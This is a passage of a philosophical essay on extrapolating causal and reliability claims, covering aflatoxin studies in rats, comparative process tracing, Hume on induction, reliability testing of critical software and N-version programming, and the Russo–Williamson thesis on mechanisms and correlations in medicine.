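This is good evidence that the rat is a better guide than the mouse. It also supports the view that aflatoxin caused some of the liver cancer in exposed people, rather than hepatitis B causing all of it. Khosrowi notes that studies of human populations also support this view, because the link between aflatoxin and liver cancer remained after researchers allowed for hepatitis B.

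The comparison doesn't show how large the human risk is. Steel observes that there were substantially more DNA adducts in human cells than in rats, which suggests that the effect in rats could be a lower limit for the effect in people. But Trott points out that the human figures came from cells in a dish and the rat figures from living animals, so the dish might account for the difference. Researchers would need to compare human and rat cells under the same conditions to rule this out.

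Even then, they would have a lower limit for adducts, not for cancer. Suppose, with invented figures, that people form three times as many adducts as rats, but human cells leave 10% of them unrepaired and rat cells leave 50%. People would then have 3 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 times as much lasting damage as rats. A lower limit for cancer therefore also requires assuming that people are no better protected than rats at any stage after the adducts form.

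Whether this case escapes the circle is also disputed. Khosrowi mentions that Reiss (2010) questioned it in a review of Steel's book. Researchers used a good deal of evidence about people, and a critic might say that this evidence alone supported the conclusion. But cells in a dish don't develop liver tumours, and a study of human populations may always have missed some other cause. The rat experiments added evidence, which the human research lacked, that this kind of DNA damage goes on to produce cancer in a living body.

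In a later paper, *Against external validity*, Reiss (2018) proposes to avoid the problem by starting with a hypothesis about the target, such as that aflatoxin causes liver cancer in people, and asking what evidence is needed to establish it. Results from animals can be part of that evidence, but investigators don't need to prove a claim about rats first and then transfer it to people. The aflatoxin research fits this description quite well too, but the researchers still needed the comparison of metabolism to decide how much the rat results should count.

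### Capacities

Nancy Cartwright had earlier suggested another way to apply causal knowledge to new situations. In *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), she argued that things have *capacities*, stable tendencies that they keep from one situation to another. For example, the earth still pulls on a pin while a magnet is lifting it. Someone who knows the strength of both pulls can predict what will happen in untried arrangements. Similarly, aspirin can have the capacity to relieve headaches even if some headaches persist.

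*Across the Boundaries* examines capacities as well as mechanisms. *Models and mechanisms*, an early statement of comparative process tracing, gives the main objection to capacities, which is that appealing to them does not adequately explain how extrapolation can work despite relevant differences between the study system and the target, or how anyone could recognise a suitable study system from limited knowledge of the target.

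Experiments on rats, for example, would suggest that aflatoxin has a capacity to cause liver cancer, while experiments on mice would suggest that it doesn't. Cartwright could say that the capacity is always there and that something in mice blocks it. This reasonably describes what researchers eventually found, but they had to compare the metabolism of the two species to find it. Until then, the idea of a capacity would not have helped them decide whether to expect the same protection in people.

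The pin and the magnet are also an unusually easy case, because physicists have a general rule for adding forces. Reiss doubts that any general rule exists for combining the factors that make a substance toxic in different species. Animals adapted to different environments may deal with the same chemical differently. If so, even an accurate list of capacities may not be enough to predict their combined effect.

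### Extrapolation without process tracing

Guala regards Steel's comparative process tracing as a more detailed version of earlier accounts based on analogy, and suggests that some extrapolations may succeed without it. According to Russo, Steel accepts that his method is a form of reasoning by analogy. Steel objects that Guala's earlier work treats the suitability of a study system as a hypothesis to test and doesn't specify where to compare the mechanisms. This leaves people who can't run the test with no way out of the circle.

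Both of them discuss the US Federal Communications Commission's 1994 sale of broadcasting licences. The possible auction rules were too complicated for theorists to predict their effects, so experimenters tested them on people in laboratories. The commission adopted the rules that had worked best, and the real auction went as expected. Reiss describes this as solving the problem by engineering. The organisers could design the real auction to resemble the laboratory one, so they didn't have to find out how an existing auction differed from it.

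The same approach can work for a source. London, for example, advises using a medical AI system only for tasks on which it has proved accurate. A hospital that does this needs to understand much less about the system, though it still has to know what to keep the same. But the harbour master can't remove the breakwater, and people often want a source because their circumstances are new.

Reiss also describes a statistical method that Guala favours. Investigators measure an effect in many study systems, estimate how it varies with features such as age or sex, and use the target's features to predict the effect there. The features needn't be causes. For example, the number of lines of code in an operating system might help to predict its price because it correlates with something buyers care about, such as ease of use. But the method requires many experiments, which are expensive, and it can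 go wrong if the features interact in unexpected ways. A feature that merely correlates with a cause may also not correlate with it in the target.

Sometimes an effect is so large that differences between cases hardly matter. Reiss gives the example of parachutes, which will prevent serious injury even in people quite unlike those who have used them so far. People can extrapolate this without process tracing or comparing bone strength first, although their confidence may come partly from knowing that a parachute slows a fall.

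Guala seems right that process tracing isn't always necessary, but the mechanism view doesn't claim that it is. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* uses research on heart disease and statins to compare process tracing with three other strategies: simply generalising from past cases, reasoning from evolutionary relatedness, and looking for the same result in several models. It concludes that extrapolation is more reliable the more directly a strategy establishes that the mechanisms are similar.

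### Predicting the effect of something new

Khosrowi thinks comparative process tracing is promising but much better suited to some questions than others. People had long been eating aflatoxin and getting liver cancer when researchers compared them with rats to find out whether the aflatoxin had caused the cancer. Khosrowi calls this *attributive* extrapolation. Governments and aid agencies more often want to know what would happen if they did something for the first time, which he calls *predictive* extrapolation.

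One of his examples is a programme that gives away bed nets treated with insecticide. Suppose it reduced malaria in one region, and an agency wants to know whether it would do so in another where nobody has such nets. The mechanism has an obvious weak point, because people have to hang the nets over their beds, and in some places they have used them for fishing instead. In Khosrowi's simplified version, the chain is

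X → Z → Y

where X is the number of nets given out, Z is the number that people install properly, and Y is the number of malaria infections. Steel's method recommends a comparison at Z. But in the new region X and Z are both zero for everybody, so there are no data on whether people who receive nets hang them up, or whether those who hang them up catch malaria less often. The agency could hand out some nets and see, but this would answer the original question directly and make the study in the first region redundant. Steel himself accepts that investigators can examine how a programme operates only where somebody has put it in place.

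A new programme can also change the mechanism. Trott repeats an example that Steel takes from the anthropologist James Scott. A government irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first both landowners and labourers were better off. But the landowners now had to harvest one crop quickly to plant the next, and they found it better to rent harvesting machines than to hire workers. They then had less reason to provide the feasts, bonuses and lenient tenancies that had secured their supply of labour. Someone who correctly understood the village's economy before the project could still have been wrong about the results. Using the pneumonia model to decide admissions would have posed a similar danger.

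Khosrowi offers some replies on Steel's behalf. Investigators can test parts of a mechanism separately. They could catch mosquitoes in the new region and expose them to the insecticide, much as cancer researchers exposed human cells to aflatoxin. They could also ask people what they would do with a free net. Some would probably say they'd use it for fishing. The answers might be unreliable, because people can be overconfident about following instructions or may say whatever they think will get them a net. Khosrowi suggests asking several groups in different ways, and asking people about their neighbours as well as themselves. Interviews couldn't show how far infections would fall, so the agency would still need the results from the first region, and the circle would not arise.

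If the region had received a similar programme before, data on it might help too. But the agency would have to assume that both programmes work through the same mechanism, and Khosrowi thinks this assumption is about as hard to justify as the original extrapolation.

*External Validity* (2022) gives a more sweeping reply, that Steel should not have asked for a way out of the circle where predictions are concerned. It argues that philosophers already have a satisfactory account of when such predictions are good, and that some of them are deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. This may be correct about the logic, but it doesn't help the agency much, because a deduction about bed nets would need a premise about whether people in the new region will hang them up, which the agency doesn't know.

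Khosrowi aims his criticism mainly at economists and policy researchers who want to rely only on statistics from the target. He concludes that process tracing can avoid the circle in many cases but perhaps not in all. A more general difficulty is that the method requires so much knowledge. Eaton counts thousands of studies on aflatoxin's roughly ten metabolic pathways. Reiss says that scientists often accept that a cause has its effect long before they understand the mechanism, if they ever understand it. He also says that Steel admits the problem is worse in the social sciences. Howick and colleagues raise four problems about mechanisms in medicine.

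Someone who wants to rely on a source in new conditions usually has to predict how it will perform, since nobody has yet seen it succeed or fail there. How hard this is depends on which stages they can examine in advance. The harbour master can take readings behind the breakwater once it is built, but until then she would have to rely on engineers' knowledge of how water moves through a narrower entrance.

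Software can be easier to examine in this respect, because people can often run part of it on new inputs before relying on it. The engineers of Ariane 5, for example, could have run the old guidance software on the velocities they expected and seen it fail in a ground test. People can also run a neural network on new inputs, but it is much harder to identify which of its parts correspond to the stages Steel would compare.

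## The view that mechanism knowledge is a record of the parts

Supporters of the reduction thesis think that all knowledge of mechanisms rests on track records, including the earlier comparisons that Steel's method relies on. They can argue as follows:

1. Someone who understands a mechanism knows what each of its parts does.
2. People know what a part does only from past cases in which it, or others like it, did the same thing.
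3. So trust in a mechanism is trust in many smaller track records.

If this is right, understanding isn't a separate ground for trusting a source.

### Hume on secret powers

The argument goes back to David Hume, though he did not state it in this form. In section IV of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume points out that people can perceive the colour, weight and consistency of bread but not the "secret powers" that make it nourishing. They still expect a new loaf that looks like the old ones to nourish them, and Hume asks what entitles them to expect this.

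Knowledge of what is inside bread also comes from experience. A biochemist today can say that bread contains starch, which enzymes in the gut break down into sugar, but she knows this from experiments on enzymes and starch, and Hume could ask why the next sample should behave like the earlier ones. Hume says everyone readily agrees that when an effect depends on an "intricate machinery or secret structure of parts", our knowledge of it comes from experience. He also considers someone who claims to have inferred, from many experiments, that things which look like bread have the power to nourish. He replies that this is the same difficulty in different words, because the experiments showed only that those particular loaves had the power at that time.

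Dragulinescu (2016) similarly argues in *Mechanisms and Difference-Making* that, in medicine, extrapolation is a problem for findings about mechanisms as well as for clinical trial results. This is because a biological mechanism consists of parts that make a difference to one another, and any of these differences may change with the conditions.

Hume also had a more radical argument. All reasoning from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, so nobody can use experience to establish this without arguing in a circle. But this applies equally to the record of a whole device and the records of its parts, so it gives no reason to prefer either. (Hume didn't want people to stop learning from experience, and thought that only "a fool or madman" would dispute its authority.)

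He did think that research into causes can trace many particular effects to a few general causes, such as gravity and elasticity, even if the causes of those remain unknown. People have seen gravity at work in far more cases than they have seen any one machine. Mechanism knowledge could therefore be very useful even if the reduction thesis is true.

### A device with five parts

Suppose a new measuring device has five parts and has given the right reading in all 20 trials. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the p for which (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, or about 14%.

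But each part is an ordinary component that has worked 100,000 times in other devices without failing. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is close to −4.6, so the 99% upper bound on each part's failure rate is 4.6/100,000, or 0.0046%. If the device fails only when a part fails, its failure rate can't exceed the sum of theirs:

5 × 0.0046% = 0.023%

Each of the five bounds comes from a method that is wrong at most 1% of the time, so the chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most 5%. The makers can therefore be at least 95% confident in the total, which is about 600 times lower than the bound from the device's own record. They would need about 13,000 runs without a failure to get a bound that low by running the whole device. The parts don't have to fail independently, because the chance that at least one fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

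The records of the parts also remain more useful when the device changes. If the makers replace one part with a new kind that has worked only 1,000 times, the bound for that part is 0.46%, and the bound for the device rises to about 0.48%. Strictly speaking, the record of the whole device would have to start again from zero. The parts may also have worked in conditions in which the device has never been used, such as extreme cold.

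A supporter of the reduction thesis can therefore agree that mechanism knowledge justifies extrapolations that a source's own record can't. They disagree with the mechanism view only about what this knowledge consists of.

The calculation assumes that the device fails only if a part fails, that the list of parts is complete, and that each part behaves in this device as it did elsewhere. Any of these assumptions can be false, and the last was false for the software reused in Ariane 5. If the list omits a seal that no other device has used, the 20 runs are the only evidence about it, and the bound returns to about 14%. Parts can also affect one another, or something outside can affect several at once.

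### Testing critical software

These assumptions matter a great deal for software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the usual requirement for civil airliners as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, counting only one of the many critical systems on board. Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable that the official requirement left out software faults.

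By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 342 years for 1,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculate that the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000.

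Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by another route. For an assessor who starts with no opinion about how often the software fails, the chance that it will run for a further t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t + t₀)

A system that has run for a billion hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for another billion without one. An assessor who can test for just 1,000 hours, but wants to conclude that the typical time to failure is a million hours, must already believe before testing that it is close to a million. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, deal with this dependence on prior beliefs by calculating the worst-case chance of future success across a collection of such beliefs.

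Very rare faults are a real concern. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Software also lacks the continuity that lets engineers infer that a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five. A program can handle one number correctly and fail on the next.

Some systems are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Faster computers have since made long simulated tests possible for other systems. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that the main doubt may then be whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers are correct. They say they have not set a fixed limit on what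 testing can show, because it depends on the system and on how much testing people can do.

When testing a whole system takes too long, engineers can try to estimate its reliability from the reliability of its parts, as in the five-part example. Littlewood and Strigini report that this has given good results for mechanical and electronic systems, where the main worry is that parts wear out. It is much less useful against design mistakes. Engineers usually derive their model of how the parts interact from the design itself, so the model tends to leave out anything the designers forgot.

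### Programs that fail together

One proposal for getting around this was to have separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system accepts the majority's answer. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions, each of which fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about

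3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹²

At one run a second, this comes to about one system failure in 93 million hours. Without the assumption of independence, the same records of the individual versions are consistent with a chance of system failure in any given hour of anywhere from zero to about 1%.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted program.

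Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. If the failures were independent, the failure counts that Knight and Leveson list for each program would imply about 127 such cases, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives the same figure. The actual number was about ten times the expected number, a gap of 100 standard deviations. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

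The programmers had made some of the same mistakes, and about half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle.

Even programs with no mistake in common can fail together if some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini explain. Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, and that each of two programs has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so if their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one input in a million. But both fail on one hard input in 100, which is one input in 10,000 overall.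 Joint failures are therefore 100 times as common as you would expect from the programs' separate records.

Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had acknowledged that the result might not apply to other problems, and said that several versions could still be worth having.

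A recent replication with AI models supports both the original experiment's result and its modest conclusion. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. In a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. One common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle will contain them.

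Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. But if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, a group of three would have failed only about 0.3 times on average. Anyone who relied on the programs' separate records would have underestimated the groups' failures by a factor of about 400.

These experiments could detect joint failures because the programs failed fairly often. In very reliable software, joint failures may be too rare to find. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failure, even though joint failures would be hundreds of times as frequent as they would be if the versions failed independently.

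### Whether anything else interferes

The records of the parts also leave out how the parts are arranged. Suppose a device has two parts, each of which fails once in 100 uses. If the parts fail independently, the device will fail about 2% of the time if it needs both, but only 0.01% of the time if one is a backup for the other. If the backup always fails along with the main part, the device will fail 1% of the time. Someone who knew only the parts' separate records could not tell which of these figures was right.

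A supporter of the reduction thesis can reply that people learn the arrangement by looking at the device, and learn how often parts fail together by testing them together. This is fair, but neither is a component regularity, because the arrangement is a fact about this particular device and the rate of joint failure concerns a combination of parts.

The makers of the five-part device also have to know that nothing else interferes. Their 20 runs show only that interference causes failures less than about 14% of the time. To lower that bound to 0.023% by testing, they would need the 13,000 runs that the parts' records were supposed to make unnecessary. This is close to the extrapolator's circle, since they would have to test the whole device thoroughly to know that they could rely on tests of its parts.

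They could appeal to a record of similar devices instead, much as researchers can check a method of predicting a neural network's failures on many other trained networks. But such records are usually short. Littlewood and Strigini consider a design method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. For someone who starts with no opinion about the method, the chance that it succeeds again is

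(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If 98 earlier devices were all free of harmful interactions, the new device has a 99% chance of being free of them too. If it does have one, the records of the parts don't limit how often it would cause a failure. Analyses of critical systems don't have a reassuring record either. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) describes expensive analyses that support claims of extremely improbable accidents as "so often wrong".

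Sometimes there are physical reasons to rule out interference. Butler and Finelli think it reasonable to assume that backup computers won't break down together if they have separate cases and power supplies, with enough shielding between them. Engineers know from long experience what shielding does. But engineers also have to assume that they have thought of every way one computer could affect another. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system designed to survive the loss of one.

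The strict reduction thesis therefore fails. Mechanism knowledge includes facts about how the parts are arranged and a judgement that nothing else matters, and neither is a record of how an individual part behaves. The objection does not rule out a broader version, on which all this knowledge ultimately comes from experience.

Software further complicates this view because some knowledge of a program comes from logic. Once someone knows what each instruction does, they may be able to prove that the program never produces a number too large to store, even on inputs nobody has tried. This is consistent with Hume's view that geometry could help people apply the laws of motion to a machine, but that they had to learn the laws from experience.

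Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs can contain errors and that they apply to a description of a system, which may not match the system in use. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting evidence of how often a supposedly proved property turns out to be false. So people may need a track record even to decide how far to trust a proof. But a proof can cover far more inputs than anyone has tested, so the reduction thesis is at least incomplete unless it includes logic.

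### Which regularities to project

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a different problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The evidence fits both descriptions equally, but the two descriptions lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds examined later.

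The same can happen with a valve in the five-part device. Its 100,000 successes fit both "this kind of valve always opens" and "this kind of valve always opens in devices made before this one". A count of successes doesn't show which regularity to apply to the new device. Goodman proposed preferring the terms that people have used most in past predictions, such as "green".

This makes the reduction thesis incomplete, since records of parts need a further rule about which descriptions to use. But it doesn't favour the mechanism view, because the record of a whole device needs such a rule too. Goodman's rule also relies on past practice, so a supporter of the reduction thesis could accept it.

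Another answer gives understanding a larger role. Roger White's *Explanation as a Guide to Induction* (2005) explores the idea that explanation is the key to telling good inductions from bad ones. White particularly emphasizes stable explanations, roughly those on which the outcome couldn't easily have been different. The valve's makers have good reason to expect it to keep opening if it has opened every time because its spring is much stronger than necessary. The same number of successes would be much weaker evidence if they had depended on a series of lucky conditions.

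If White is right, the reduction thesis fails, because explanations help determine what a record is worth. But White's reply is not decisive. Woodward (2024), in *Inference to the Only Explanation*, denies that explanations generally have this role. He thinks finding explanations is a separate aim of science, and that how well a hypothesis would explain the evidence is not usually a guide to whether it is true. London's cases of patients harmed by plausible but untested theories are a reason to take Woodward's view seriously. People can also test how strong the spring is, and a supporter of the reduction thesis would say that those tests, rather than the explanation, determine what the record is worth.

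Some philosophers think Hume went wrong by rejecting necessary connections. According to *Necessary connections and the problem of induction* (2011), David Armstrong and Brian Ellis argued that people who accept such connections can solve the problem of induction but Hume's followers can't. On Ellis's view, electrons repel each other because of what they are, so anything that didn't repel electrons would not be an electron.

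This may be true of electrons, but it doesn't give people a new way to find out what the next particle will do. If repelling other electrons is part of being an electron, people still need to know whether the next particle is an electron. Hume had already observed that a thing's secret nature could change while it went on looking the same. Cartwright's capacities face the same difficulty. So this reply is about what mechanisms are, and people's evidence about them may still consist entirely of records.

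John Norton's account of induction is harder to reconcile with the reduction thesis. He holds that facts about the particular subject, not a universal rule, make an induction good. For example, chemists can infer the melting point of all bismuth from a few samples, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element usually share such properties. They can't generalize this way from a few samples of wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

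Hume wondered why people need many experiments before they rely on a result, when each experiment seems just like the last. On Norton's account, the number they need depends on what they are studying. One careful measurement may be enough for bismuth, while thousands of measurements of one kind of wax may be little evidence about another. A valve's 100,000 successes are good evidence about the new device only if the facts about valves make it likely that the new device will behave the same way.

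If Norton is right, mechanism knowledge can't be just a collection of success counts, because people need to know something about the parts to decide how far each count extends. But he accepts that they learn these facts through other inductions. Chemists learned that samples of an element are alike by studying many samples of many elements. Norton's account is compatible with Hume's claim that knowledge of mechanisms comes from experience, but not with the stronger claim that it adds nothing to the records of the parts.

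## The view that each kind of evidence needs the other

The joint-evidence view holds that people normally need both to test a device and to know how it works. Testing the whole device can reveal interference that nobody thought of, and knowing how it works can show how far its successes are likely to extend. The best-known version comes from medicine. *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (Russo and Williamson, 2007) argues that medical researchers base causal claims on physical mechanisms as well as statistics, and that an account of causation based on only one of these is inadequate for such claims.

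Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, states the resulting Russo–Williamson thesis more exactly. To establish that A causes B, researchers normally need to establish that:

- A and B are correlated, even after allowing for confounders (factors related to both, such as a common cause); and
- some mechanism links A to B and can account for the correlation.

To establish a claim, researchers must be confident both that it is true and that further evidence won't overturn it, so that they can use it as evidence for other claims. A doctor may reasonably act on less, for instance when a treatment is cheap and doing nothing is dangerous. The thesis requires researchers to know that a mechanism exists, but not its details. The word "normally" allows for exceptions. If a failure to treat someone causes a blood clot, for example, no mechanism connects the missing treatment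 to the clot.

### What each kind of evidence can miss

A correlation between A and B can have many explanations besides A causing B. B may cause A, or a confounder may cause both. Doctors may have treated one group differently, or researchers may have measured so many outcomes that one was bound to show a correlation by chance. When the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) assessed mobile phones, the largest study had found a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers, and a large Swedish study had similar results. But the evidence for a mechanism was weak. According to Williamson, IARC thought the correlation was most likely due to chance or bias, and it did not establish that phones cause cancer or rule it out.

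Evidence of a mechanism has a different weakness, which philosophers call *masking*. A mechanism can work as expected while another one, perhaps unknown, cancels its effect. For example, exercise burns calories but also increases appetite. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, point out that exercise makes soldiers on controlled diets lose weight, but people who can eat what they like may lose less or even gain some. Masking also occurred in the pneumonia data, where intensive care more than cancelled the added danger from asthma.

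The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so each can make up for the other's. A study of outcomes measures the net effect of every mechanism, including unknown ones, and knowledge of mechanisms can help rule out confounders. Supporters of the thesis compare the combination to reinforced concrete, in which the concrete resists compression and the steel resists tension.

IARC's assessments of aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, are an example. In 2002, IARC had evidence that herbs containing the acid caused cancer, but not enough to blame the acid itself. When IARC looked again some years later, the studies of people had hardly improved, but the evidence about the mechanism had become strong, and IARC concluded that the acid causes cancer.

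### Evidence and plausible stories

Doctors once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because a baby on its back seemed more likely to choke on vomit. Studies comparing sleeping positions later showed that this advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths. Some critics conclude that doctors should disregard mechanisms. Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, reply that in many such cases people had a compelling story about a mechanism, but nobody had properly examined the evidence for it. They say much the same about a trial in which drugs for irregular heartbeats increased deaths.

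People need a way to grade evidence of a mechanism before a prediction fails. Otherwise, this reply would let them dismiss the evidence behind any failed prediction as a mere story. Dragulinescu reproduces an early grading scheme by Brendan Clarke and others. Under this scheme, the grade rises with each independent method or research group that confirms a feature of the mechanism, and as more of the features are found. It is also higher if similar mechanisms are known elsewhere and if the mechanism works under a wide range of conditions. Failed confirmations, gaps, weak analogies and fragile mechanisms lower the grade.

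*Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine*, the book that includes *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, turns this into a procedure. Reviewers ask whether the methods behind the evidence are reliable, whether the researchers guarded against the usual errors, and whether the results agree. They rate the overall quality of the evidence by how likely further research is to change their confidence. They then give the claim one of seven statuses: established, provisionally established, arguable, speculative, arguably false, provisionally ruled out or ruled out.

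On this view, a causal claim is only as well established as the weaker of two claims, that the cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism links them. So even a well-supported mechanism would not have established that babies were safer sleeping on their fronts, unless someone had also compared how many died in each position.

The grades still depend on judgement. Parkkinen and colleagues offer their checklists as rules of thumb for experts, not as a mechanical procedure. They also note that two of their criteria tend to conflict, because the laboratory systems that scientists understand best are usually very unlike people.

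### Grading an extrapolation

For an extrapolation, reviewers have to grade the claim that the mechanisms in the study population and the target are sufficiently alike, including that nothing in the target masks the effect. They can use comparative process tracing or less direct strategies, such as reasoning from shared ancestry. They look especially at any component on which the whole mechanism depends, such as the slowest step in a chain of chemical reactions. They lower the grade if a counteracting mechanism is likely in the target, if the mechanism is too complex to predict, or if researchers have only inferred it by analogy.

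Suppose that studies of the target alone leave a causal claim speculative. Parkkinen and colleagues then combine the other evidence as follows:

| Causal claim in the study population | Similarity of mechanisms | Causal claim in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Established | Established |
| Established | Provisionally established | Arguable |
| Provisionally established | Established | Arguable |
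| Established | Arguable or speculative | Speculative |
| Ruled out | Established | Ruled out |

So without evidence that the mechanisms are alike, even many excellent animal experiments would show nothing about people. GRADE, another system for rating medical evidence, is more lenient. Under its guidance, reviewers treat one group of people as a good guide to another unless they have a compelling reason to think the biology is very different, an approach close to simple induction.

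Some of IARC's decisions fit the stricter approach. IARC concluded that benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical found in smoke, causes cancer in people, even though it had no studies relating people's exposure to their cancer rates. It relied on evidence that the chemical causes cancer in animals and excellent evidence that the mechanisms are similar in humans. IARC did not conclude the same about d-limonene, a compound in citrus peel that causes cancer in male rats, because the effect depends on a protein that only male rats have.

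By 1982 researchers had established that DEHP, which manufacturers use to soften plastics, causes cancer in animals. In 2000 IARC lowered its rating of the danger to people because the liver tumours in rats and mice seemed to result from a pathway that didn't matter in humans. By 2011 researchers had found other pathways to cancer, some of which do matter in humans, and IARC raised the rating again. The evidence in 2000 had counted against one pathway but hadn't ruled out others.

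Masking can also be hard to rule out. Nikolai Anitschkow's experiments, which he reviewed in 1933, showed that dietary cholesterol causes atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries, in rabbits. He also had good evidence that people have the same mechanism. But rats and various other animals that aren't herbivores didn't get the disease from cholesterol, so something in their bodies might have counteracted its effect, and people might have had the same protection. Williamson thinks scientists were right not to treat this evidence as establishing that cholesterol causes the disease in people.

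### Two explanations of one record

The same reasoning applies to a source. Its record shows a correlation between its answers and the truth, and people want to know whether whatever produced this correlation also works on questions they can't check. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions, and there are two hypotheses about how it does so:

- H₁: it uses a method that works equally well on all the questions, so it is right 99% of the time on both checked and unchecked ones.
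- H₂: it relies on a clue that only the checked questions contain, so it is right 99% of the time on those and 50% of the time on the rest.

This is a realistic worry for AI models, because of underspecification. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the expected success rate on unchecked questions is

0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 50% = 74.5%

By Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Another success on a checked question has a 99% probability under both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the odds. Even a million more successes would leave the estimate at 74.5%. The record is still useful as evidence against hypotheses on which the source is bad at the checked questions too. Ten successes in a row are over 900 times as likely from a source that is right 99% of the time as from one that guesses.

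Now suppose that researchers look inside the source and find something four times as likely on H₁ as on H₂, such as a calculation that doesn't seem to use the clue. The odds become 4 to 1, and the expected success rate is

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 50% = 89.2%

To raise the estimate to 98%, they would need evidence 48 times as likely on H₁ as on H₂. If they could check even a few of the unchecked questions, the answers would be very informative. A right answer is 1.98 times as likely on H₁, so two right answers would raise the estimate almost as much as the evidence from inside. A wrong answer is 50 times as likely on H₂. Looking inside is therefore most valuable when people can't check any questions of the new kind.

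The estimate is also unstable, because the true rate is either 99% or 50% and later evidence could move the estimate a long way towards either. Parkkinen and colleagues would not treat a claim as established on such evidence, however precise the calculation. A supporter of the reduction thesis would also point out that the factor of four most likely comes from experience with other sources.

A more serious problem is that the result depends on having listed the right hypotheses. Under a third hypothesis, H₃, the calculation the researchers found is real, but another part of the source interferes with it on the unchecked questions and lowers the source's success rate there to 50%. Give H₁ and H₂ a probability of 45% each and H₃ 10%. The evidence from inside is as likely under H₃ as under H₁, so the estimate rises only to 83.3%. More evidence of the same kind could never raise it above about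 90%, because it can't distinguish H₁ from H₃. This is another case of masking, and researchers who hadn't thought of H₃ would report 89.2% without noticing a problem.

### Treatments with unknown mechanisms

Jeremy Howick's objection to the Russo–Williamson thesis was that doctors had accepted aspirin, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation on the basis of clinical studies, without knowing how they worked. Williamson doubts that clinical studies alone led doctors to accept them, since aspirin and anaesthesia were arguably well established before anyone tested them systematically. His main reply is that researchers can know that a mechanism exists without knowing what it is. If enough good, independent trials find a large effect in the same direction, and researchers can exclude chance, bias and other explanations, some mechanism must be responsible. He admits that trials rarely meet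 these conditions.

This reply makes the thesis easier to defend but less helpful to someone who wants to trust a source beyond its record. It allows a good enough record to provide both kinds of evidence, but knowing only that some mechanism exists doesn't show where it will stop working.

The thesis still differs from the record view, because knowledge of mechanisms can justify rejecting a trial's result. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici published a randomised trial of prayer for patients who had had bloodstream infections in Israel between 1990 and 1996. The prayers took place in 2000, years after the patients had recovered or died, yet they were correlated with the length of hospital stays. Leibovici didn't mean the study seriously, and Williamson thinks it would be ridiculous to infer an effect, because no mechanism compatible with science could produce one. A statistician could also reject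 the effect by giving it a very low probability in advance, but presumably because it lacks such a mechanism.

### Useful but not indispensable

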